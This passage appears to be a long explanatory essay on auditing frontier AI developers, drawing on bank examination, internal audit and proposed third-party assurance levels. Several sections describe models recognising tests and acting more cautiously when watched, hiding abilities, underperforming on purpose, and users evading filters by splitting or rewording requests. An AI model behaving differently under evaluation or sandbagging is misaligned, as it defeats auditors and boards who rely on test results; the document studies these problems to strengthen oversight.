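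On 4 November the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic systems. OCC (2026), which uses the administration's new name for AI, "Super Intelligence", bases the strength of controls on what could go wrong rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need tighter controls than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework sets no requirements for banks. The framework treats some principles of model validation as potentially useful but lets banks adapt the independence and frequency of checks to each use.

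### Resident examiners

The largest American banks also have government examiners who work with them all year, often in the banks' offices. The OCC employs those who examine national banks, and the regional Federal Reserve Banks employ those who examine the parent companies. Examiners can inspect a bank's records, question its staff and demand explanations from its managers. If they find a serious weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", which the bank's board and managers must address. Their agency can also impose fines or restrict the bank's business.

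These powers are much stronger than those of an assessor with a contract. A bank cannot dismiss an examiner, and the fees it pays to fund the OCC are compulsory. Anthropic has said that the outside evaluators it admits are like resident examiners, but a company cannot give anyone the legal powers of the state.

Examiners had access to JPMorgan but did not find the problem in time. The OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the bank had withheld information from them, but also that the OCC had failed to follow up reports of repeated limit breaches. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that New York Fed staff had identified risks in the Chief Investment Office years earlier but had not carried out the examinations they planned (Federal Reserve OIG, 2014).

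Examiners may go easy on a bank because they have come to share the outlook of the people they supervise, a problem called supervisory capture. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, interviewed staff for a confidential review of the New York Fed and described a culture too deferential to banks. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, later alleged that the New York Fed had fired her for refusing to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without settling what had happened. Her secret recordings, which journalists published in 2014, included cautious discussions among colleagues about how hard to press the bank.

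Interviews and recordings cannot show how common such behaviour is. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) could compare how both treated the same bank. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks in states with more lenient examiners also failed more often. The paper found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. Concern for the local economy explained more of the difference.

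That study supports the idea that an examiner's employer affects their judgement, but it does not isolate the effect of working inside a bank. Nobody has assigned resident and visiting examiners to banks at random. The OCC generally moves its lead examiners to another bank after about five years. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act similarly requires lead audit partners to rotate off a client after five years.

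Examiners can also see a problem clearly but act too slowly. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, according to a review led by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. After breaching its interest-rate limit in 2022, the bank had changed its model's assumptions, which lowered the reported risk, much as JPMorgan had done ten years earlier.

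The OCC has since revised its standards for criticising banks to concentrate on issues that materially affect a bank's safety, soundness or compliance with the law, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* had reported in June 2026 that examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations.

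### Validating an AI model

An AI company could fairly easily give its own validators the position they have in a bank. It could employ skilled testers who had no part in training the model, pay them for the quality of their reviews, and let them block a release or restrict it to a few customers. It could also keep a list of every model in use, including those its own staff use before release. The validators would still work for management, so the board would need someone else to check that they used their authority.

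Testing the design would be harder. The developer of a mortgage model can explain why it includes income, but nobody chose the billions of numbers inside a large language model one by one. When a model's theory is hard to assess, the 2026 guidance allows validators to put more weight on other evidence, such as comparisons with other models or measures of how interpretable the model is. Banks already do something similar with models whose suppliers will not reveal the code. They vary the inputs, compare the results with those of other models and track the model's performance on their own customers.

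The largest gap is in outcomes analysis. A bank that makes thousands of loans a month soon learns how many borrowers default. An AI company can likewise count how often its filters block harmless questions or its coding tools introduce bugs. But it has no such record for the disasters that its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon.

A record with no catastrophes would be weak evidence that the risk of one is low. Suppose a company claims that each new model has less than a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe. To support that claim at 95% confidence from outcomes alone, it would need 299 independent releases without one, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. At one major release every 110 days, that would take about 90 years.

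Assessors must therefore rely on substitutes, such as the success rate of hostile testers, near misses and experiments in simulated settings. They must judge how well each substitute represents the real danger, and they cannot use past data to settle that judgement as they can for a mortgage model. Banks face a milder version of this problem with models that forecast many years ahead, for which the 2011 guidance suggested early-warning measures while the evidence accumulates. The guidance also let a bank hold extra capital in case a model proved wrong, which works when the worst outcome is a financial loss that the bank can absorb.

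## An internal audit function for AI developers

A bank's model validators work for management, so its internal auditors check that the validators do their job and report their findings to the board. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argued that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic should have a similar arrangement for AI safety. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues worked out what it might look like in practice. Outside AI, internal audit is standard at listed companies, financial firms and public bodies.

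### What internal auditors would add

A head of internal audit would tell directors how far to trust what executives say about how dangerous a new model is. Schuett gives four reasons why a company's own safety tests may mislead the board. The company may never test for some dangerous ability. Laboratory results may not predict what the model does in real use. The people who run the tests often built the model and want to release it. Finally, most tests measure only behaviour, so a model that recognised a test might hide what it can do.

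Auditors could question how the company chooses its tests and challenge optimistic interpretations when staff discuss a worrying score. Those with enough technical skill could test for deception themselves. They could also hire an outside team to attack the company's security.

Internal auditors could also check how developers apply their safety frameworks. In these frameworks, several developers have committed to pause work on a model if their safeguards are too weak for its abilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. They might comply with the wording of the framework and ignore its purpose. Auditors could look for this by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents.

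OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information and lied to them. Schuett cautions that nobody can say what internal auditors would have changed, but the directors would at least have had an official source of information independent of Altman.

Internal auditors might also hear from worried employees. Suppose an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for saying so. The engineer could go to an internal auditor, who does not answer to the research lead. Because the auditor works inside the company, the engineer could describe secret research without leaking it. Boeing's engineers had no one like this to go to, and their complaints never got past middle managers.

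### Two reporting lines

Internal auditors need someone to approve their expenses and get them into meetings, and a board that meets a few times a year cannot do this well. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) therefore give the head of internal audit two reporting lines: a functional line to the board, for what the auditors examine and find, and an administrative line, usually to an executive, for the daily running of the department.

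| | Board | Executives |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and dismissing the head | Authorises both | Give the board their views |
| The head's performance review and pay | Gives its views | Run the process, after asking the board |
| Audit plan and budget | Approves both | Handle routine administration |
| Access to staff and records | Asks whether anyone is restricting it | Make sure the auditors get it |
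| Private meetings with the head | At least once a year, preferably every quarter | Do not attend |

The Institute of Internal Auditors recommends that the head of internal audit report administratively to the chief executive. To show the conflict that can otherwise arise, it gives the example of a head of internal audit who reports administratively to the finance chief and has to audit the treasury, which the finance chief also runs. An AI company would make the same mistake if it placed its auditors under the head of research and had them audit safety tests that the head of research runs.

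The Standards are weak on pay. They require the board only to give its views, so an executive can still decide the auditor's bonus. A company could go further and let the audit committee set the bonus.

The head of internal audit must confirm the department's independence to the board at least once a year and report anything that may have damaged it, such as executives delaying information, cutting the budget too far or pressing auditors to change a finding. However, the board, executives and head can agree that one of the usual conditions is unnecessary, provided the head documents the reasons and what will replace it. Directors of a company that claims to follow the Standards should ask whether such a document exists.

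### Scope, staff, access and timing

Gomez and colleagues compare the options for each design decision and say which they think suits a frontier developer, rather than proposing one design for every company.

Internal auditors can examine the model itself, the systems around it and the decisions about it. For the model, they check whether the safety tests measure its real abilities and whether its filters withstand attack. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce specialists and can delay a release. For the surrounding systems, they check, for example, who can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and whether monitoring catches misuse. Ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills for this. For governance, they check who may approve a release and what those people knew when they approved it. This is the cheapest of the three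 audits because auditors can do most of it with interviews and documents.

The cheapest audit can also give false comfort. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures, but it left known weaknesses in its software unpatched, and attackers used them. Gomez and colleagues rate a combination of all three kinds of audit as the most resilient and the most expensive.

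For staffing, they prefer an in-house head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists for particular audits. A fully internal team knows the systems and keeps sensitive information inside the company, but outsiders may doubt that it can judge its own company impartially. An outside firm is quick to set up and has long experience of auditing, but it has to receive sensitive data, may know little about the technology, and may hope to sell the company other services. A company can change its arrangement later, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from a fully outsourced function in 2018 to a largely internal one by 2024.

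Outside specialists do not always need to see the raw evidence. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work, it relied mainly on the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions. This protects the company's secrets, but the reviewer has to trust the answers.

Auditors recruited from a company's own safety teams bring useful knowledge but may end up reviewing their own work, so Gomez and colleagues call for a cooling-off period. The Standards require a 12-month cooling-off period for a head of internal audit who has temporarily run another department. During that time, an independent third party must provide assurance for that department.

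How much the auditors can conclude depends largely on their access. They can learn who is supposed to make decisions from organisation charts and board minutes, and judge whether a control is well designed from written procedures. To find out whether staff actually use the control, they need evidence such as interviews and incident records. To check the model or its technical controls directly, they need test results, system logs and sometimes the model's weights, which could cause enormous harm if stolen.

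Under the Standards, internal auditors should have unrestricted access, but Gomez and colleagues think a developer should vary access by role. Generalists would read policies on the company's normal network. Technical auditors would examine the most sensitive material in a "clean room", on computers that log all activity and have no outside connection, with the clipboard and screen capture disabled. A company can also limit the auditors' time and number of queries. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, accepted such limits when it studied the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models. If a company refuses technical access even with these precautions, its auditors should give only limited assurance and explain what they could not check.

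The audit plan and the audits themselves follow separate schedules. Revising the plan takes little work, so Gomez and colleagues treat a yearly plan with updates during the year, perhaps every quarter, as the minimum. A plan written in the summer of 2025, for example, would have needed revising by November. In August Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which humans were still closely directing its model, and by November it had disclosed a campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work.

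Audits take a lot of time and effort from everyone involved, including safety engineers, who must stop work to answer questions. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose auditing governance and other slow-changing controls yearly, and auditing an area more often after a serious incident or a jump in a model's abilities. When something unexpected happens, auditors can do a rapid review in six to eight weeks, but it gives only limited assurance. Automated checks can monitor access logs and similar records all year, although someone must then audit the checking software.

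### One audit from plan to follow-up

Staff at AI companies often use new models before the public can. Gomez and colleagues observe that outside assurance mostly leaves out the risks of this internal use. In a hypothetical example of an audit that uses the steps in their paper, a company's safety framework requires five tests for dangerous abilities before anyone outside the training team may use a model.

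The head of internal audit starts with the company's risk register, a list of dangers ranked by likelihood and impact. It includes the risks that staff might misuse an unreleased model and that a test might miss a dangerous ability. The head traces how each could lead to harm and marks the points where a control should prevent it. One of these points is the approval step before internal use. Nobody has audited that step, so the head adds it to the year's audit plan, and the board approves the plan.

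The auditors first check whether the rule is clear and find that it does not specify whether an updated version counts as a new model. They then ask the testing team for its records, which list 12 versions and 60 completed tests. Taken alone, these records would indicate full compliance.

Instead, the auditors ask the security team for a log of every version that staff could open, and find 14. Two had no tests at all, because the research lead considered them minor updates. For another two, staff gained access before the last tests had finished, which made four tests late. The framework required 14 × 5 = 70 tests, and the company completed 56 of them on time:

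56 ÷ 70 = 80%.

Financial auditors look for unrecorded debts in much the same way.

A completed test can still be worthless if it was run on a different model from the one staff used, or if the testers did not try hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. The auditors therefore compare the digital fingerprint of each tested file with that of the file staff used, and they bring in an outside specialist to judge the testers' effort.

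Their report gives the finding a severity rating, explains its possible impact and recommends that the access system block any model without five test results attached. It also records management's reply, the person responsible for the fix and a deadline. The research lead replies that the two updates were too small to create new dangers. This may well be true, but the framework has no exception for small updates, and a research lead should not make one alone. The board receives both the finding and the reply.

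Three months later the company reports that it has fixed the problem, and the auditors return to check. In the original audit, 4 of the 14 versions broke the rule. If nothing had changed, the chance that the next three versions would all comply is

(10 ÷ 14)³ ≈ 0.36,

so three good results prove little. The auditors would need nine in a row to bring that chance below 5%. It would be quicker to try to open an untested model and see whether the system refuses.

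### Evidence on whom auditors report to

Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results. These findings are encouraging, but they may arise because well-run companies are more likely to pay for good auditors. The studies also do not show that having the auditors report to the board helps.

That assumption had received little systematic testing when *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) described an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors. The experiment varied the level of fraud risk and whether the auditors reported to management or to the audit committee. Auditors felt more personally threatened when they had to report high risk to the committee, so they gave it lower risk assessments.

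A direct line is supposed to do the opposite. One plausible explanation is that a warning to a manager can stay private, while a warning to the committee may embarrass executives the auditor sees every day and who influence the auditor's pay. Committee members might also ask why the auditor didn't find the problem sooner. Norman and colleagues concluded that the committee itself can create conflicts of interest and threaten independence.

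The result complicates the argument for having auditors report directly to the board, which assumes that managers are the people who soften bad news. If auditors soften it themselves before writing the report, the directors will receive a weak report even though no manager has edited it. This happened to the pollution regulator in Gujarat.

A direct line to the board could still be better overall. In the invented example of a chain of three managers, about 51% of findings reached the board intact. If auditors told those managers everything, they would have to soften almost half of their findings when reporting directly to the board before the direct line did worse. The experiment measured changes in risk assessments, not how often auditors soften findings, so it does not show which effect is larger. It also concerned fraud, and auditors may behave differently when the danger is a weapon or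 a cyberattack.

The experiment suggests that boards should ask for the facts behind each rating, because an auditor can easily lower a rating from "high" to "medium" but would have to lie to turn 56 tests out of 70 into 70. Private quarterly meetings may also help, because an auditor who meets the directors regularly does not have to request a special meeting to deliver bad news. Norman and colleagues also tested whether assessing the components of fraud risk separately helped auditors, but this method, which was developed with external auditors in mind, did not bring the expected benefits.

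Cynthia Cooper's warning to WorldCom's audit committee shows how valuable internal audit's direct access to the board can be when someone is willing to use it. But Cooper was unusually determined, and a company should not rely on finding someone like her.

### Objections

Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett suggests that companies train professional auditors in AI and AI governance specialists in auditing. Outside specialists can fill some of the remaining gaps. The shortage matters more for some audits than for others. In the invented audit, finding the two missing versions took access to the right log and some persistence, but judging the quality of a biological weapons test takes a specialist. Expertise does not guarantee a careful audit, however. JPMorgan's reviewers were specialists and still approved a faulty model.

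Another worry is that internal auditors would themselves tick boxes, confirming that a policy exists and a committee has met. Companies may like this kind of audit because it makes them look responsible with little effort. Gomez and colleagues include sample checks that are harder to satisfy with paperwork, such as looking for documented cases in which the safety framework stopped or substantially changed a decision. If a company has released ten models and its auditors cannot find one such case, directors should ask whether the framework affects anything. Such checks answer only part of the objection, because there is no settled method for auditing a frontier AI company, and any method may go out of date quickly.

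Internal audit would also delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that added weeks or months. He argues that a delay can be in a company's interest, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after Google's Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example is not very persuasive, since a rival's earlier launch could also cost a company money. The better argument is that a serious flaw in a safety test is a good reason to delay.

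The hardest objection to answer is that internal auditors are still employees. The board can protect them from dismissal, but they may hope to move to the research department, and shares in the company would give them a financial interest in successful launches. A company could pay them in cash rather than shares and bar them from moving straight into teams they had audited. Schuett accepts that executives often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, which is another reason to have outside auditors too.

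More assurance may leave directors understanding less than before if internal auditors, outside evaluators and safety staff report separately, each with their own scale of risk. Schuett recommends common terms and, where appropriate, joint reports. Joint reports should still record disagreements, or the assessors may settle on wording that none of them would have chosen alone.

### Which developers have one

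Schuett found no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function, though he noted that companies might have one under another name or not mention it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) later scored the published frameworks of 12 companies. Seven scored zero on the involvement of internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, with 50%, and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25%.

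None of the 12 frameworks clearly described a full internal audit function for AI safety. Microsoft's comes closest, as it mentions independent internal audit, but it does not make clear whether the auditors examine the controls on AI risk. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies have written, and a company may do more or less than its framework says. Large listed developers will have internal auditors for their accounts and other ordinary business, and some of these auditors may have begun to look at AI safety without the company announcing it.

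Other safety roles are easy to mistake for internal audit. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train and deploy models, and so could not independently audit those decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also takes part in management's decisions, because it reviews the evidence on a model's risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. If such a team answers to executives, internal auditors would still be needed to examine its work.

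## The proposal for audits of frontier AI companies

Internal auditors can give directors an independent view of a company's safety work, but they remain its employees. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed outside audits for the companies with the most capable AI. Miles Brundage, who led the work, was a policy researcher and adviser at OpenAI for seven years until he left in 2024. Alongside the paper, he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit intended to develop standards for these audits and encourage companies to accept them.

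AVERI does not intend to become a large audit firm, though it plans some pilot audits. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed for 14 staff and two years of work. According to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*, no donor supplies most of the money, but OpenAI, Anthropic and three other AI companies have offered it free use of their models. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that test models for AI companies. They know the field well, but they would get more work if audits became common.

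### What the auditors would examine

In the paper's definition of an audit, outside experts verify a company's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require secure access to non-public information. Verification alone would not be enough, because a company that promised very little could keep every promise and still be dangerous. An internal audit department does not meet the definition, however well the board protects it, because its staff are not a third party.

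These audits would cover deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files; the theft or sabotage of models and data; and harm that develops through people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They would not cover broader economic effects.

The auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the developer, which the paper calls an abstraction error. Suppose an auditor tests a company's best-known chatbot and finds that its safeguards work well. The company may also have an internal research model with weaker safeguards. The company may relax a filter or connect the chatbot to a new tool the week after the test. The chatbot may refuse a dangerous request but answer it when a user splits it into harmless-looking pieces across several accounts. If thieves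 copy the model's weights, they can run it without the filters the auditor tested. At least two frontier developers have lost AI research secrets to theft.

Auditors would study a company's models and the systems around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters because training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing power. If a company cannot explain what a tenth of its chips did last month, it may have trained a model without telling the auditor, or it may not know what its own staff are doing.

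### The four assurance levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) show how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They do not rate the company's safety, so an audit with a high AAL could still conclude that the company's safeguards are poor. The levels partly depend on how much access the auditor has to a model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning, and white-box access includes the weights.

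| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Mainly black-box, but with several versions of the model and the option to switch filters off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says, including how it trained the model | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box; samples of training and test logs; records of incidents and decisions; interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
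| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box for all models; training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

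An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such a review would catch obvious dangers and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but not a model the company had hidden or an ability that took unusual skill to bring out. The paper acknowledges that some other professions would not call this an audit.

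At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and compare the company's written rules with what staff did. They might conclude that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. This is the lowest level at which an auditor could expect to notice that a company had reported only its favourable test results.

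AAL-3 auditors can look into anything that worries them and watch the company make major decisions. AAL-4 is for situations in which the company, or a government behind it, may be trying hard to cheat. The paper's example is an agreement between the United States and China on basic AI safety rules. AAL-4 methods include surprise inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and taking apart samples of hardware to look for tampering.

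In January 2026 the best outside assessments were only at AAL-1. One of the first was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. Most other evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art. It forecast that AAL-2 would become practicable by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if investment began soon.

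Access has improved since then. METR staff now work inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's. OpenAI has signed agreements with four assessors, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these provide less than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. Good access alone is not enough for AAL-3, which also requires several accredited auditors, a body that can inspect their work, and payment from someone other than the company.

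### Claims and materiality

A financial auditor starts with management's assertions, for example that $40 million of pumps exist and belong to the company. The equivalent for an AI company is a safety claim, such as "our safeguards prevent the model from giving a novice useful help with a biological weapon". The paper compares the reports that developers publish with new models to financial statements, and safeguards to internal controls.

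Much of the difficulty is that companies' claims are imprecise. An auditor can check whether a pump is in a warehouse, but "useful help" could mean many things. Developers often describe their safeguards too vaguely for anyone to verify, and their safety frameworks set very high bars for what counts as an unacceptable risk. Before testing a claim, an auditor would have to get the company to specify which users, kinds of help and model version it covers.

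Omissions are also harder to find than in accounting. A financial auditor looking for unrecorded debts can check later payments and suppliers' copies of bills. When a company trains a model in its own data centre, there is no supplier's bill for the model. Computing records are the nearest substitute, but computing power is hard to track reliably, so at the lower levels auditors mostly have to accept the company's figures. If a company withholds information without a good reason, the paper proposes that auditors assume the worst, much as a financial auditor can refuse to give an opinion.

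Materiality is also hard to carry over from financial auditing. Financial auditors can set a limit in dollars, divide it among accounts and add up the errors they find. The risk thresholds in a safety framework have no common unit. Weaknesses in safeguards may also be tolerable separately but dangerous together. For example, if a filter lets through harmless-looking fragments and a monitoring system misses people with several accounts, a patient user could assemble something dangerous. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its importance, since a single employee could walk out with a model's weights on a USB stick.

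### Three thousand attacks

Testing a safeguard looks at first like testing a financial control, where 60 properly approved payments out of 60 suggested a failure rate below 5%. Suppose an auditor instead sends a model *n* dangerous requests, and the safeguard blocks every one. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which that chance falls to 5%:

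(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

With 60 trials, the bound is 3 ÷ 60, or 5%, as in the payments example. To support a claim that the safeguard fails less than 0.1% of the time, the auditor needs 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 trials without a failure. If one attack succeeds, the required number of trials rises to about 4,700.

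An automated system can send 3,000 requests in an afternoon, so the sample size is not the main obstacle. But even a rate of 0.1% may be too high. If people send a million dangerous requests a year, 1,000 will get through at that rate. Supporting a rate of one in a million would take three million trials, and judging whether each answer would help someone build a weapon may require an expert.

The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the test. A company's employees do not usually try thousands of ways to get a payment past the finance department, but someone attacking an AI system can keep rewording a request. At a failure rate of 0.1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. The attacker can post the successful wording online, and the failure rate may be close to 100% for everyone who copies it. The Frontier Model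 Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that developers may discover the most dangerous attacks only after release, when many different people start probing the system.

Repetition can make a test look more thorough than it is. Suppose the 3,000 requests are 30 basic ideas, each reworded 100 times, and the rewordings nearly always succeed or fail together. The auditor then has closer to 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%. Skilled human attackers who change tactics as they learn will find more weaknesses, but the formula doesn't apply to their work because there is no fixed failure rate to estimate. For this kind of testing, an auditor could more sensibly report how many hours of expert effort the safeguard withstood.

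If a company changes its filters every week and the auditor can run 500 trials in that time, each version gets at most 500 trials, which gives a bound of 0.6%. The auditor can combine results from several versions only by assuming that the changes made no difference. Developers sometimes change a model without telling the people testing it, and the paper reports that this has spoiled evaluations already under way.

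The most awkward assumption is that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported an experiment that kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to give more cautious answers and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they recognised the person. Newer models don't, which makes the effect harder to detect.

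Suppose a model recognises 90% of an auditor's requests as tests and always refuses them. Only 300 of the 3,000 trials then measure its behaviour in ordinary use, so the real bound is 1%, ten times the reported one. If the model recognises every test, the trials support no bound. Running more of the same tests does not help, just as checking more forged bank documents would not have helped Wirecard's auditors.

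Auditors can reduce the problem by making tests look like ordinary traffic, and at AAL-2 they can examine a model's internal workings for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is less convinced that randomly sampling real conversations would help, because it does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem right, since real conversations can show whether test results carry over to normal use, but a company would want to find a dangerous ability before a customer does.

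### Opinions that expire

An auditor's opinion that a model is safe is partly a forecast, and the company can undermine it by changing one setting, whereas an opinion on the 2025 accounts can remain correct whatever the company does in 2026. The paper therefore proposes that each conclusion specify the model version, the safeguards and how customers access the model. If any of these changed materially, the conclusion would automatically lapse or drop to a lower level until the auditor had completed a review.

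The schedule would resemble the one Gomez and colleagues propose for internal audit, with a governance review once or twice a year and automated monitoring of the model's day-to-day behaviour. This only works if the auditor and company agree on which changes are material, and nobody has settled how large a gain in ability should trigger a new review. If the trigger is too sensitive, the opinion will lapse every few days and directors will soon ignore the notices, but if it is too lax, they may rely on an opinion that no longer describes the system.

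### The missing rulebook

AI auditors have no equivalent of accounting standards. They would have to draw on regulations, industry practice and companies' own policies, none of which is detailed enough to settle most disputes. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations that includes AVERI and METR, published its first standard in December 2025. It covers matters such as conflicts of interest, access and the right to publish. Brundage calls it a "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed gold standard.

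Official work has not filled the gap. In August 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency, released a draft evaluation framework for comment. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the framework helps organisations design their own tests and does not prescribe a single set. That is reasonable because hospitals and banks use AI differently, but it will not let a director compare one developer's results with another's.

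Without outside standards, auditors can check a company against its own promises. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes an Illinois audit law, passed in July 2026, that works this way. Knowing whether a company keeps its word is useful, but such a law also gives companies a reason to promise less.

Jake Taylor, who set up the US government's AI testing centre and now runs an AI company, argues for public, standardised testing tools in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026). Public tests would make results comparable, but a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass them. Accounting standards do not have this drawback, because knowing the rule for valuing stock does not give a company more goods in its warehouse. The paper suggests publishing the goals of an audit but keeping some test questions secret and forbidding companies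 to train on them.

### An auditor of auditors

The paper also proposes a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB to inspect AI auditors. The nonprofit could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation, and a government would approve its standards. It could pay more than a government agency, which matters because AI companies compete for the same people. One way to inspect an audit would be to give a second auditor the same access and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

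Repeating an AAL-2 audit could take months, whereas repeating a pollution reading in Gujarat took a short visit. It would also expose the company's secrets to a second group of outsiders. There would be far fewer audits to inspect than in accounting, because few companies build frontier AI. An inspector therefore could not calculate a meaningful failure rate for each audit firm and would have to judge nearly every case individually.

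Recent turnover on the PCAOB's board suggests that political control is another risk. To make an AI inspector harder to capture, the paper suggests drawing on several sources of funding, choosing many board members from outside the AI and audit industries, and giving more than one government a role in appointing the board. Each measure would make the body more independent but slower to set up.

Until such a body exists, the paper proposes that independent watchdogs report publicly on the quality of audits at least every quarter. Public criticism may embarrass a careless auditor, but it cannot stop one from working. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked in November who audits the AI auditors, which was still an open question. Avani Desai's company sells AI assurance, so it might benefit from stricter accreditation, but the question is fair.

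Existing liability rules also do not fit AI audits well. A small testing organisation that approved a model could face claims far larger than its fees, so it might avoid the riskiest models, which most need an audit. An audited company might also sue over an honest report that hurt its share price. The paper therefore favours limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, designed so that the auditor or the developer remains responsible for harm.

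### The board's part

The full report would go to the board, the relevant executives and sometimes regulators. It would give the auditor's conclusions and reservations, the reasoning behind them, the assurance level and recommended fixes. It would also list anything the auditor had left out and why, including any refusal of access. That list may be the most useful part of the report for a director, because it shows where managers did not want the auditor to look.

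Executives could correct factual errors in a draft report and reply to its findings, and the final record would include their objections where appropriate. The company could then publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary was fair. This would make it harder for managers to publicly play down findings that had alarmed the board.

The audit would also examine the directors. An auditor who asks who approved a release, and what they knew at the time, may find that the board approved it after a brief discussion. Letting independent directors appoint the auditor, as listed companies must, would keep managers from picking a lenient one, but directors also have reasons to want a clean report, especially if a bad one would delay a launch they had supported. Because a fee set by the board is still the company's money, this supports the paper's rule that payment at AAL-3 should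 come from outside the company.

The paper called for urgent research into other ways to pay auditors, with progress by the end of 2026. According to Stan, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for board reviews.

A full report is useful only if someone acts on it. In November 2026 Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who used to lead responsible-AI work at Meta, argued that outside testing alone would not make frontier models safe. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports her case for audits that can affect what companies do. A board could give an audit some of that influence by agreeing in advance which findings would delay a release.

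### The developers' view

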